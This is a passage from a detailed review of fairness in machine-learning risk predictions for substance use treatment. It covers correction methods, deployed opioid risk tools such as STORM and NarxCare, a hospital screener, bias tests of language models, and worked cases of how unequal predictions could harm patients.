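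Two later papers instead used collaborative learning, which trains a model on each group and then combines what the models have learned. Lucas and Yang (2025), in *A Collaborative Learning Approach for Fairness in Prediction of Substance Use Disorder*, report that it reduced the disparity by race from 0.091 to 0.049, while the AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.823. The method did not significantly change the disparity by sex. They think it helps mainly when one group is very small. Only 10 percent of the data came from non-Caucasian patients, compared with 35 percent from women.

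Lucas, Ngo and Yang (2026), in *Explaining Fairness Enhancement with Collaborative Learning for Prediction of Treatment Completion*, then grouped similar patients to find out who benefited. In some clusters, the combined model corrected more of the group-specific models' errors. In these cases, combinations of features often outweighed the single strongest sign of risk. A clinic can use this kind of analysis to see which patients' predictions changed, which it cannot learn from an average disparity.

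### A shared threshold and a test with nine variables

In *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, Yaseliani, Hasan and colleagues (2024) predicted which people in a national survey had opioid use disorder, not how patients fared in treatment. Of 32,893 people, 207 had the disorder. For each of five variables, including race and income, the researchers compared two groups and looked for a single threshold for both that minimized the sum of the gaps in true positive rate and specificity.

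In the preferred neural network, the sum for Black and White people fell from 46.6 to 4.9 points, but nearly all of this improvement comes from two people. The test data contained only three Black people with the disorder. The model identified one of them at the original threshold and all three at the lower one.

The same study has one of the few tests of a correction for income. In a second version of the network, the sum of the gaps between people with incomes below $20,000 and everyone else fell from 29.9 to 8.9 points. With the lower threshold, the network found nine of the ten low-income people with the disorder, up from none, but it also wrongly flagged 55 percent of low-income people without it, up from about 1 percent. In the preferred network, the income gap barely changed.

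The researchers then combined the five thresholds in a weighted vote. With the preferred network, the vote found 38 of the 41 people with the disorder in the test data, up from 29, but false alarms rose from 175 to about 640. The share of flagged people who had the disorder fell from 14.2 to 5.6 percent. The published results for the vote cover everyone together, so they do not show whether the gaps between groups stayed small. (For the second network, a results table gives the vote's specificity as 41 percent. The 59 percent in the text is correct, since it matches the reported accuracy.)

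In a 2024 preprint, *Machine Learning Techniques with Fairness for Prediction of Completion*, Roberts-Licklider and Trafalis tried to correct for nine variables at once in data from 30-day rehabilitation programs in Oklahoma: gender, race, ethnicity, age, education, employment, marital status, pregnancy and veteran status. They calculated how often people with each combination of two or three characteristics completed treatment, and built weights from those shares instead of using the standard reweighing formula.

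They report a demographic parity ratio of 0.95 after reweighting, with "only a small decrease in accuracy". Yet the accuracy of their best support vector machine, the type of model they focused on, rose from 63.7 percent before reweighting to 86.1 percent afterwards. A fairness correction should not raise accuracy this much. The increase may have occurred because weights calculated from the outcome gave the model information about the answers it was supposed to predict. Until someone reproduces the result, it is poor evidence that a developer can correct for nine variables with little loss of accuracy.

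### Equality by making patients worse off

If a model wrongly flags 57 percent of Black patients and 30 percent of White patients, a developer can close the gap by raising the White rate to 57 percent. The model then passes the parity test, but no patient is better off. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality.

Exponentiated gradient reduction nearly removed the disparity in Wang and colleagues' dropout model. If flagged patients lose their take-home doses, this change would wrongly penalize many more White patients and bring Black patients almost no benefit. If flagged patients get a phone call instead, the objection to the change is much weaker, because the adjusted model finds about three-quarters of the dropouts in both groups, up from 56 percent among White patients.

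Leveling down can be unavoidable when a model ranks one group's patients less accurately. In the smartphone study of alcohol lapses, the AUC was 0.13 lower for participants who were not White or were Hispanic. Changing the thresholds can't improve the ranking within that group, so equalizing both error rates would require making more errors for non-Hispanic White participants.

One response is to require a corrected model to meet minimum standards. Yaseliani and colleagues set these at a true positive rate of 70 percent and an accuracy of 50 percent. The minimums apply to the whole sample, so the model's performance can still fall below them in a small group. The accuracy minimum is also very low for a disorder that affects 0.6 percent of the sample, since a model that flags nobody would be 99.4 percent accurate.

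A stricter rule would forbid any correction that raises either error rate in any group. All three corrections of the dropout model would fail this rule, because each produces more false alarms for White patients and misses more of the Black patients who drop out. A clinic that uses these methods to narrow the gap therefore has to decide how large an increase in errors it will accept.

A clinic could also expand the help available. If it phoned every flagged patient, it would make about 160 more calls per 1,000 patients with exponentiated gradient reduction than with the original model, and about 84 of those extra calls would reach people who were going to drop out. With enough staff, the clinic can help the group it was missing without taking many calls away from the other. Extra staff would not make the flag any fairer if it were used to impose restrictions on patients.

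Better data could reduce errors in every group, and Wang and colleagues call for richer records that follow patients over time. But greater accuracy may not remove a disparity. Retraining the model of prolonged opioid use on veterans' records did not remove its disparity for patients with earlier opioid prescriptions.

### Why insurance and housing are nearly untested

None of these studies tried to correct a disparity by insurance or housing status. Yaseliani and colleagues came closest by including income, but they warn that their survey may underrepresent people who are homeless.

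Missing data are the main obstacle to correcting disparities by insurance. Reweighing and exponentiated gradient reduction require each patient's group during training, and separate thresholds also require it for each prediction. In TEDS-D, many states do not report insurance at all. If a developer treated "unknown" as a group and equalized its error rates with those of Medicaid patients, the correction would partly adjust for differences between states that report insurance and states that do not.

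Correcting the model may also be the wrong remedy. If self-paying patients leave early because their money runs out, a model adjusted to predict longer stays for them would be wrong more often, and they would still need funding to stay.

Housing status is unknown in only 2 percent of the episodes that Wang and colleagues used, so missing data do not explain the lack of tests for housing. Calculated from their published counts, the weights for predicting stays of more than 180 days are 1.25 for homeless patients who stayed that long and 0.89 for homeless patients who did not. Both are further from 1 than the corresponding weights for Black patients in the dropout model. However, housing can change during treatment, so a clinic that used separate thresholds for homeless and housed patients would have to decide whether to change a patient's threshold when they find a home.

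## What happens when a risk score reaches a clinician?

Published research doesn't show any clinic using the length-of-stay or retention models described so far. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* covers studies up to July 2026 and identifies only two AI tools in routine addiction care: a hospital screener for opioid use disorder and a platform that predicts relapse in people with alcohol use disorder. A company could sell a retention model without publishing anything about it, so clinics may be using unpublished ones.

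Most evidence about risk scores in practice comes from their use in related areas rather than in addiction treatment itself. Two large US systems, STORM and NarxCare, score people who take prescribed opioids, usually for pain. Other tools search hospital records for patients who may need addiction treatment.

| Tool | Who sees the result | What should happen next | What researchers measured | Results by patient group |
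|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | Clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration | A team reviews the patient's care | Deaths, overdoses and other events in a randomized trial | Outcomes by race at similar scores, but not the effect of reviews by race |
| NarxCare | Prescribers and pharmacists | The company's documents disagree | Accuracy among patients from three states | None public as of 2023 |
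| Hospital screener | Any clinician who opens the patient's chart | A consultation with addiction specialists | Consultations, medication and readmissions | Accuracy by race before launch, but not the effect by group |
| Emergency department alert | Emergency clinicians | A check for trial eligibility and buprenorphine | Accuracy against doctors' chart reviews | Planned |

### STORM and the trial of case reviews

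The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) built the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) to estimate each patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. A dashboard shows the risk as a percentage, the factors behind it and recommended precautions, such as a supply of naloxone. In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centers to review the care of every patient in the top 1 percent of risk. According to AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, the review teams include experts in pain and behavioral health, who change the treatment themselves or send recommendations to the patient's other clinicians. The VHA warned half of the centers to expect extra oversight if they completed too few reviews, as *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes.

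The agency then extended the order to the top 5 percent, patients with an estimated risk above 6.09 percent, and tested the extension in a stepped-wedge trial. All 140 medical centers began as controls and were randomly assigned to switch to the wider rule in either February or August 2019. The trial included 44,042 patients whose scores fell between the top 1 and top 5 percent and followed each of them for up to 127 days.

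Under the wider rule, 29.8 percent of these patients had a case review, compared with 4.2 percent of the controls. The odds of death were 22 percent lower after adjustment (odds ratio 0.78, 95 percent interval 0.65 to 0.94). Overdoses, falls, suicide-related events and other recorded harms did not change significantly. Reviews may have led doctors to notice and record more of these events, which would hide a benefit.

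The result for deaths is encouraging but less certain than one would expect from a randomized trial. The unadjusted death rates were almost the same, 6.7 percent for controls and 6.9 percent under the wider rule, so the benefit appears only when the analysis adjusts for month, medical center and patient characteristics. A stepped-wedge trial needs to adjust for time, because every center switches from the control condition to the wider rule as the trial goes on. But the researchers also added deaths as an outcome after the trial had begun.

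The effect is also large relative to the number of extra reviews. An odds ratio of 0.78 implies that about 8.7 percent of patients would have died without the wider rule, 1.8 more per 100 than died with it. The rule produced about 26 extra reviews per 100 patients. If those reviews account for the whole effect, they prevented about 7 deaths per 100 reviews, or four-fifths of the deaths expected among patients at average risk. Either the teams reviewed patients at much higher risk than average, or something else contributed, such as chance or the "very high" risk label on the dashboard.

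Not all patients seem to have benefited. In *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, Li, Barr and colleagues (2023) analyzed 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioid therapy. The wider rule lowered their chance of having opioids discontinued by 11.2 percentage points and their chance of dying by 3.3 points.

However, among 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial, the odds of death within 90 days were 74 percent higher under the wider rule (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.06 to 2.87). The increase was greatest among those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it. Their odds of death were almost six times those of control patients, though the interval is wide (1.85 to 18.58).

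These results are consistent with reviews helping when they keep a patient in care and harming when they end with the patient abruptly losing opioids, but they do not prove it. The last group is defined by what happened after the diagnosis, and a patient who died within days had little time to receive another prescription. The wider rule could also have changed which patients received a diagnosis. Even so, the results are a warning that a program designed to help can lead to restriction for some patients.

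The trial's main results adjust for race, sex, age and homelessness but report a single effect for all patients. A separate study, *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among Veterans* (2023), compared 84,473 patients with scores just below the top 5 percent. At similar scores, Black patients were less likely than White patients to have a recorded overdose or suicide-related event within six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also less likely than White patients to die. The same score meant a lower risk for a Black patient than for a White one, so the scores were not calibrated across groups.

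Age explains some of the difference in deaths. Among patients under 65, only Hispanic patients had significantly lower odds of death than White patients, according to The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model*, an account by the research group behind the study. Asian patients made up 0.5 percent of the sample, or about 420 people, so the finding for them is based on few deaths. The actual gap in events could be larger than the recorded one, because White veterans more often get care outside the agency, and its records miss those overdoses.

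### NarxCare and refused prescriptions

US states keep records of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and NarxCare, software from Bamboo Health, adds scores to them. A doctor considering a prescription, or a pharmacist filling one, sees an Overdose Risk Score between 0 and 999, which represents the patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose.

Estimates differ on how widely states use it. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* counts 52 of the 54 US monitoring programs, while *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 44.

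McElfresh and colleagues, one of whom helped develop STORM, compared the two systems. They found three public studies of the overdose score, all of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score predicted opioid-related outcomes to some extent, about as well as simpler warning signs. No public study had compared its accuracy between groups of patients or measured its effect on overdoses, deaths or prescribing. STORM's developers tested their model on 1.1 million patients and reported that it predicts less well for older, non-White and female veterans.

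The two systems also differ in how clinicians are expected to respond to a score. A high STORM score leads to a defined review. NarxCare's marketing materials describe its score as a way of "raising awareness" and not as a basis for clinical decisions, but its user guides recommend specific actions for particular score ranges. McElfresh and colleagues expect some clinicians to refuse treatment because of a score, since some already cite monitoring records when refusing prescriptions or dismissing patients from a practice.

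Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from the company's technical description, using California's monitoring records and a national set of insurance claims. The company's document describes a logistic regression that uses prescribed doses and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. The company trained it on more than 5,000 overdose deaths and 500,000 other patients in one Midwestern state. The rebuilt models had a positive predictive value (precision) of 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the 0.75 that the company reports.

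This gap doesn't show that NarxCare is inaccurate, and the researchers don't say it does. They predicted treatment with medication for opioid use disorder in one dataset and opioid-related diagnoses in the other, rather than overdose deaths. Precision also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. The company's published figures imply a true positive rate of about 57 percent. If it tested the model on equal numbers of cases and other patients, a precision of 0.75 would mean a false positive rate of about 19 percent. In California's records, where about 1 percent of patients had the outcome, a model with those rates would have a precision of 0.03. Without the company's test data, outsiders can't tell whether the original model is better than the copies.

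The Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. According to Anson, in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*, the group argued that the software deprives many patients of opioids and other controlled drugs. The FDA rejected the petition as outside the scope of its petition process, so it did not rule on whether the scores are safe.

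*Center for U.S. Policy wants NarxCare off the market*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Bamboo Health's statement on its website that NarxCare helps clinicians "make more informed prescribing decisions". This general description doesn't answer the petition's claims, which are hard to test because individual reports of refused pain treatment cannot show how often the score was the reason.

Zack and Skryabin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, still describe such scores as incompletely validated. (Zack works for an AI company.) They recommend that the scores remain advisory, that the software show the prescriptions behind each one, and that clinics prohibit refusals based on a cut-off. They also note that monitoring records can lack methadone from opioid treatment programs, so a score may miss an important part of a patient's care.

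### Why the same gap can help or harm

As with the dropout models, a gap in false positive rates can mean extra help or extra harm for the same group, depending on what happens after a patient is flagged. If a flag leads to a case review, the group with more false alarms gets more reviews. The falsely flagged patients did not need a review to prevent an overdose, but it might still improve their pain treatment. The burden falls mainly on staff and on other patients, who wait longer. If a flag leads a pharmacist to refuse a prescription, more people in that group lose pain relief even though they would not have overdosed.

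The effect of the racial difference in STORM's scores also depends on how clinicians use them. If everyone above a cut-off gets a review, Black veterans qualify at a lower actual risk than White veterans, so more of their reviews go to people who would have been safe without one. If clinicians used the same cut-off to stop opioids, more Black veterans would lose treatment without good reason. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* reports that Black patients received lower doses in hospital, so they may already be at a disadvantage.

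The deaths among newly diagnosed veterans suggest that a developer's intention doesn't determine which reading applies. An audit of a system in use should therefore record, for each group, how many flagged patients got naloxone, a consultation or a changed prescription, and how many had their opioids stopped.

### Alerts that offer treatment

In 2023 the University of Wisconsin's hospital introduced a screener meant to help offer patients treatment. Some of the researchers who developed the text classifier that missed more Black patients also developed this newer model. Each time a clinician enters a note, the screener processes it and recalculates the patient's risk. When the estimate exceeds 5 percent, anyone who opens the chart sees an alert recommending a consultation with addiction specialists and a check for withdrawal.

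*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) compared hospital stays from March to October 2023, when the screener was running, with stays from the same months of 2021 and 2022, 51,760 stays in all. The final paper appeared in 2025 as *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*. Because the researchers compared periods instead of assigning patients at random, other changes between 2021 and 2023 could have affected the results.

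| Outcome | Before | With the screener | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction consultation, all stays | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93 to 1.28) |
| Medication for opioid use disorder, all stays | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69 to 1.09) |
| Readmission within 30 days, patients who had a consultation | 13.7% | 7.9% | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.91) |

Consultations did not become less common with the screener, which is what the researchers designed the study to show. Neither consultations nor medication clearly became more common.

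The alerts can explain only part of the fall in readmissions. They appeared during 157 hospital stays and led directly to 34 consultations. Clinicians ordered the other 233 consultations in that period without using the alert. At the earlier readmission rate, about 5 of the 34 patients would have returned within 30 days. Even if none did, about 11 of the estimated 16 avoided readmissions would remain unexplained. The alerts may have prompted some clinicians to order a consultation by the usual route, or the mix of patients who got consultations may have changed. Among all hospital stays, the odds of readmission did not change.

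UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* describes the 47 percent lower odds as a comparison between patients whom the AI identified and patients whom clinicians referred. The study compared everyone who had a consultation in one period with everyone who had one in the other. The article also reports savings of $108,800, but that is the amount the hospital spent to avoid 16 readmissions, at $6,800 each.

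The published regression tables adjust for race and insurance but give a single effect of the screener for all patients. Across both periods, the adjusted odds of receiving medication were 1.68 times as high for White patients and 1.20 times as high for Black patients as for patients of mixed, other or unknown race. Readers would need the change over time for each group to tell whether the screener widened or narrowed that gap.

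A patient whom the risk score misses could lose a lot. *Hospital Addiction Consultation Service and Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Ober, Murray-Krezan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 325 hospital patients with opioid use disorder to an addiction consultation team or usual care. In the consultation group, 57.3 percent started medication in the hospital, compared with 26.7 percent in the usual-care group.

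An alert that is usually right can still miss many patients. Li, Iscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time*, built an alert to identify patients with the disorder in three emergency departments for a trial of support for starting buprenorphine. In 2025 it flagged 3.3 percent of 866,569 visits, or about 77 a day. Doctors who reviewed a sample of charts agreed with 89.3 percent of the flags. About 4 percent of patients without a flag also had the disorder, and because so many patients had no flag, the alert found only an estimated 40 percent of all cases (interval 24 to 64 percent). The missed cases could be concentrated in one group without affecting the 89.3 percent figure. The researchers plan to report results by subgroup.

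The Previct Alcohol platform combines breathalyzer tests with a model that warns caregivers of a likely relapse. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* reports that the risk of a relapse longer than three days was 18 percent lower with these warnings than without. The comparison was not randomized and comes without a margin of error, and the review identified no fairness assessment.

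### Do clinicians follow the scores?

The few figures from these tools suggest that clinicians often ignore prompts to do more. The Wisconsin screener produced 4,328 alerts, a median of 10 per flagged hospital stay, and clinicians dismissed about nine in ten without giving a reason. All six clinicians who answered a survey before the hospital-wide launch called the alert helpful.

A clinician may dismiss an alert without disagreeing with it. The alert reappeared each time someone opened the chart until a clinician acted, so a surgeon might have dismissed it and left the decision to a colleague. Clinicians marked fewer than 3 percent of alerts as inappropriate. Someone ordered a consultation through the alert in 22 percent of flagged stays, which is a better measure of how often clinicians followed it.

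Even under the wider mandate for case reviews, fewer than a third of the STORM patients it covered had one during follow-up, and the extra work strained staff at many centers. Li, Iscoe and colleagues report that EMBED, an earlier decision-support tool, did not increase the share of emergency patients who started buprenorphine.

Zack and Skryabin worry about the opposite problem, automation bias, which means accepting a computer's output without checking it. A clinician might ignore an alert that creates work but follow a score that justifies saying no. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared how the same clinicians respond to each.

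Clinicians' choices can also create a disparity that the model does not have. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the patients who need treatment, among both homeless and housed patients. If clinicians act on 15 percent of those flags for homeless patients and 30 percent for housed patients, 12 percent of the homeless patients who need treatment get help, compared with 24 percent of the housed patients who need it. An audit of the model would still find equal true positive rates. The published results for STORM and the Wisconsin screener do not show whether clinicians followed flags equally often for different groups.

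### Identical cases, different patients

Some newer tools use language models, which can recommend an action in words instead of producing a score. Researchers can test them by writing one medical case, changing only the patient's race, income or housing, and comparing the model's recommendations. The virtual twins method described earlier is similar, but it compares patients' estimated outcomes.

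*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes an experiment in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black or unhoused. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these differences, which clinical guidelines did not justify.

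*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that models trained to avoid harmful answers still gave some patients lower priority because of race or socioeconomic status when the models had to choose between patients. The same bias could arise if a clinic asks a model who should get the last residential place, and a test that presents one patient at a time could miss it.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese models, is the closest of these experiments to pain care. One of the models, Qwen, rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's and suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients.

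These experiments used written cases, so they do not show what clinicians would do with the models' answers. Race alone should not change the advice in an otherwise identical case, but housing sometimes should. If a clinic gave a language model Denise's record twice, once with the shelter and once with a rented flat, the model might reasonably recommend residential care only for the shelter version. If it also recommended fewer take-home doses for that version, the clinic would have to ask whether the shelter's locked storage made that restriction unnecessary.

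## How could an unequal prediction harm a patient?

A gap in predictions between groups can lead to an injury in four steps:

1. The model makes a wrong or unduly low prediction more often for one group.
2. A clinician or manager makes a decision because of the prediction.
3. The decision changes the patient's care.
4. The change in care makes the patient's health worse.

Wang and colleagues, like other auditors, measured the first step in past records. Evidence on the second and third comes from opioid risk scores and hospital alerts, not from retention or length-of-stay models. The fourth step doesn't depend on a model, and researchers have studied it for decades. That evidence is strong for patients who lose methadone or buprenorphine, weaker for those who get a shorter course of counseling or residential care, and mixed for those whose doctors reduce their opioids for pain.

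### Losing methadone or buprenorphine

*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 studies that followed people during and after treatment. The table gives deaths per 1,000 person-years (1,000 people followed for one year, or 2,000 for six months).

| Medication | All deaths, in treatment | All deaths, out of treatment | Overdose deaths, in treatment | Overdose deaths, out of treatment |
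|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone | 11.3 | 36.1 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| Buprenorphine | 4.3 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

People who leave treatment may already be in worse health or using more drugs, which would exaggerate the difference in deaths. But in the six studies that adjusted for factors such as age and severity of drug use, the ratio of deaths out of treatment to deaths in treatment stayed the same or grew. Unrecorded factors, such as a family crisis, could still explain part of the difference.

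The weeks after stopping treatment are especially dangerous because patients lose their tolerance to opioids. In *Opioid agonist treatment and risk of mortality*, Pearce, Min and colleagues followed 55,347 patients in British Columbia between 1996 and 2018. In the first week after stopping methadone, patients died at 84 times the rate of people of the same age and sex in the general population. In the first week after stopping buprenorphine, they died at 31 times the general population's rate. More than 12 weeks after stopping methadone, the death rate was still 7 times as high as in the general population.

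The counting method probably inflates the first-week figures, because a patient who takes a last dose on Monday and dies on Wednesday counts as having stopped treatment, even if they meant to come back. When Pearce and colleagues counted deaths in the first few days of a gap as deaths in treatment, the overall risk of death out of treatment fell from 2.5 to 1.6 times the risk in treatment.

Fentanyl has made it more dangerous to be out of treatment. Before it arrived in British Columbia, the risk of death was 2.1 times as high out of treatment as in treatment. By the end of the study, it was 3.4 times as high. Chambers, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of opioid overdose during buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder*, followed 8,676 people in Rhode Island for up to a year after they started buprenorphine. The risk of an overdose was 61 percent lower on days covered by a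 prescription than on other days. Eleven people died of an overdose on covered days (2.6 deaths per 1,000 person-years) and 56 on other days (14.9 deaths per 1,000 person-years).

*Primary care-based buprenorphine taper vs maintenance therapy for prescription opioid dependence* (Fiellin, Schottenfeld and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which 113 patients were randomly assigned either to continue buprenorphine or to come off it over three weeks. Of those who continued, 66 percent completed the 14-week trial, compared with 11 percent of those who came off. Their urine samples were also free of opioids more often (53 percent against 35 percent). Because patients were assigned at random, differences in motivation are an unlikely explanation for these results. The trial was too small to compare death rates. *Buprenorphine Maintenance is More Effective than Taper* (Rastegar, 2015) concludes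 that clinicians should not set arbitrary time limits on this treatment.

Many patients stop treatment within weeks. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* (Kleinman, Larney and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,882 people in Ontario who started treatment within a year of an overdose. Half of those on methadone had stopped within 25 days, half of those on buprenorphine had stopped within 16 days, and 6.4 percent of the whole group died within a year.

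### A Black patient wrongly flagged as likely to drop out

Marcus, an invented patient, is 58 and Black. On his first day of methadone treatment, a model flags him as likely to drop out, but he will stay on methadone for years. Wang and colleagues' dropout models made this mistake far more often for Black patients than for White patients.

If the clinic responds by phoning Marcus, the mistake takes up a few minutes of his time. If it refuses him take-home doses, he has to travel to the clinic for each one, paying fares and perhaps missing shifts at work. If he quits treatment because of the travel, the clinic will record the dropout that the model predicted, and a model trained on those records will associate patients like him with dropping out.

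The flag could also change how staff treat Marcus. A counselor who reads "likely to drop out" as "unreliable" may put less effort into his care, and if Marcus notices, he may stop telling the counselor when he has used drugs. *Practical guidance for navigating buprenorphine discontinuation* lists stigma among the reasons patients want to stop buprenorphine, though nobody has measured whether a flag adds to that stigma.

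A clinician could catch the error by comparing the flag with Marcus's attendance over the following weeks and asking whether the restriction would be justified without the score. The clinic could also delete admission flags after a month, when staff can rely on attendance records instead.

### A homeless patient missing from the outreach list

In the University of Bristol's *Opioid Agonist Therapy reduces mortality risk among people with opioid dependence*, a researcher suggests that software could rank patients by their risk of dropping out, so that services can give more support to those who need it. A patient the software misses would not get that support.

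Being missed by a prediction model is especially dangerous for homeless patients. *A classification model of homelessness using integrated administrative data* reports that fatal opioid overdoses were 9 to 23 times as common among people classed as homeless as among everyone else, depending on how homelessness was classified. Much of this difference may arise because opioid use is more common among homeless people, so it overstates the difference between homeless and housed patients in treatment.

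*Office-Based Addiction Treatment Retention and Mortality Among People Experiencing Homelessness* is closer to the case here, as it covers homeless people who had all used an office-based addiction program. These patients died at a rate of 29.0 per 1,000 person-years, and overdoses caused 52 percent of the deaths with a known cause. Overdoses caused about a quarter of deaths among 60,092 homeless people in Boston, according to *Drug Overdose Mortality Among People Experiencing Homelessness, 2003 to 2018* (Fine, Dickins and colleagues, 2022).

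Suppose Denise, the invented patient in the shelter, has started buprenorphine and is about to stop. Homeless patients drop out more often, so an uncorrected model would probably miss a smaller share of their dropouts than of housed patients' dropouts. Denise could still be left off the list if she gave her sister's address at admission and was recorded as housed, if the developer reweighed the data by housing, which lowers homeless patients' scores, or if the clinic lists only patients with a working phone.

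She would lose the weekly calls and the help with finding a home. If she then dropped out of treatment, she would also lose the protection of the medication. Even without a better model, staff can catch such cases by adding anyone who misses an appointment to the list, whatever their score, and by asking each patient for a second contact, such as a shelter worker.

### A self-paying patient predicted to need a short stay

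The belief that longer treatment works better comes largely from studies that followed patients without assigning them to a length of stay. The largest one described in *The Continuing Care Model of Substance Use Treatment* followed 10,010 patients who entered 96 US programs between 1991 and 1993. Those who stayed at least three months in outpatient or long-term residential care later used fewer drugs.

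Patients who stay in treatment differ from those who leave. They may be more motivated, have better insurance or have a safer home. Zaller, Gorvine and colleagues (2022), in *Providing substance use disorder treatment in correctional settings*, warn that the apparent benefits of staying in treatment could result from selection bias. They knew of only one randomized trial of prescribed treatment length, which offered 85 people either 4 or 16 weeks of therapy. The longer course had slightly better results, but few people in either group completed their assigned course.

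There are at least two more such trials. *The effects of planned duration of residential drug abuse treatment on recovery* (McCusker, Bigelow and colleagues, 1997) compared 3 with 6 months in one program and 6 with 12 months in another. Patients assigned to 6 months instead of 3 went longer before using drugs again (hazard ratio 0.74, meaning their rate of return to drug use at any given time was 26 percent lower). But a longer planned stay did not significantly reduce the severity of patients' drug, alcohol, legal or employment problems in either program, and the researchers found no overall benefit beyond 6 months.

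Patients who leave treatment early tend to overdose more often than those who complete it. *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder*, a study from Ontario, reports that 2.8 percent of patients whom programs discharged early against their will had an opioid overdose within 28 days, as did 2.0 percent of those who chose to leave early. The paper gives the rate for patients who completed treatment as 0.09 percent, which may be a misprint for 0.9 percent. Patients whom programs discharged against their will may already have been at higher risk, so the early discharge may not have caused the difference.

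Paul, another invented patient, pays for his own outpatient sessions. The length-of-stay audit found that models predict long stays much less often for self-paying patients than for patients on Medicaid or Medicare. If Paul's counselor takes a predicted short stay as a sign that he needs little care, she may plan six weeks of sessions instead of sixteen and never help him apply for insurance. Losing the later counseling sessions may or may not harm him, but the likely harm is much greater if the plan also ends his buprenorphine.

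Evidence about overdoses among uninsured patients is indirect. Chambers and colleagues found that patients who overdosed were more likely to have Medicaid than patients who did not overdose, and *Practical guidance for navigating buprenorphine discontinuation* notes that gaps in insurance can interrupt treatment. Neither source gives an overdose rate for uninsured patients.

Paul's counselor could catch the error by writing down how long he needs treatment before she looks at the score, and then asking him how long he can afford it. If he can't afford all the treatment he needs, he needs funding, and the prediction is no reason to shorten his care.

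### When a stay is too long

A wrong prediction in the other direction can also do harm. *Does retention matter?* reports that methadone patients who stayed in treatment longer reduced their drug use more. Among outpatients and long-term residential patients, the reduction grew with length of stay up to a point and then shrank. The patients who stayed longest may have been the most ill, so this doesn't prove that the extra time harmed them.

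Patients who spend unnecessary time in residential care lose wages and time with their children, and may lose a job or a tenancy. At an assumed price of $300 a day, 30 unneeded days would cost a self-paying patient $9,000. The bed is also unavailable to someone else. *The effectiveness of alternative planned durations of residential drug abuse treatment* (McCusker, Vickers-Lahti and colleagues, 1995) reports that patients were less likely to complete the longer programs in its trials. A patient who would have finished a shorter program can therefore be recorded as a failure in a longer one.

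Kursuncu and colleagues' audit treats groups with high selection rates as advantaged, although those groups could be the most exposed to unnecessarily long stays.

### A patient with chronic pain wrongly scored as high risk

Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues (2019) found in *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy* that doctors reduced the doses of 22.4 percent of long-term opioid patients in 2017, up from 10.5 percent in 2008. In nearly a fifth of these tapers, the fastest rate of reduction was more than 10 percent a week.

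The studies of what happens next disagree:

- Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, studied 19,377 patients. In the second year after a taper began, overdoses or withdrawal were 1.57 times as frequent as before the taper, and mental health crises 1.52 times.
- Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, used insurance claims for 199,836 patients to imitate a trial. An overdose or suicidal crisis followed in 0.96 percent of cases with a stable dose, 1.10 percent with a taper and 1.28 percent with an abrupt stop. The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from the first.
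- Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, found about half the rate of overdose among patients who began a taper (hazard ratio 0.52, 95 percent interval 0.33 to 0.82). The result depends on 75 patients who overdosed.

The studies may disagree because their patients and the care they received differed. Zhou and colleagues studied people who had only recently moved to long-term high doses, in a health system with a program to support tapering. Larochelle and colleagues studied patients on stable doses and excluded those with signs of opioid misuse, so their results apply best to patients whom a model wrongly flags. Those results imply 1.5 extra overdoses or suicidal crises for every 1,000 such patients who taper.

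Ruth, a hypothetical 61-year-old patient, has taken the same dose of an opioid for back pain for ten years. She recently moved house and changed doctors, so her record shows several prescribers and pharmacies, and a model that predicts opioid misuse classifies her as high risk. Her new doctor refuses to renew the prescription. Ruth faces pain and withdrawal, and she may turn to street opioids or stop seeing doctors about other illnesses.

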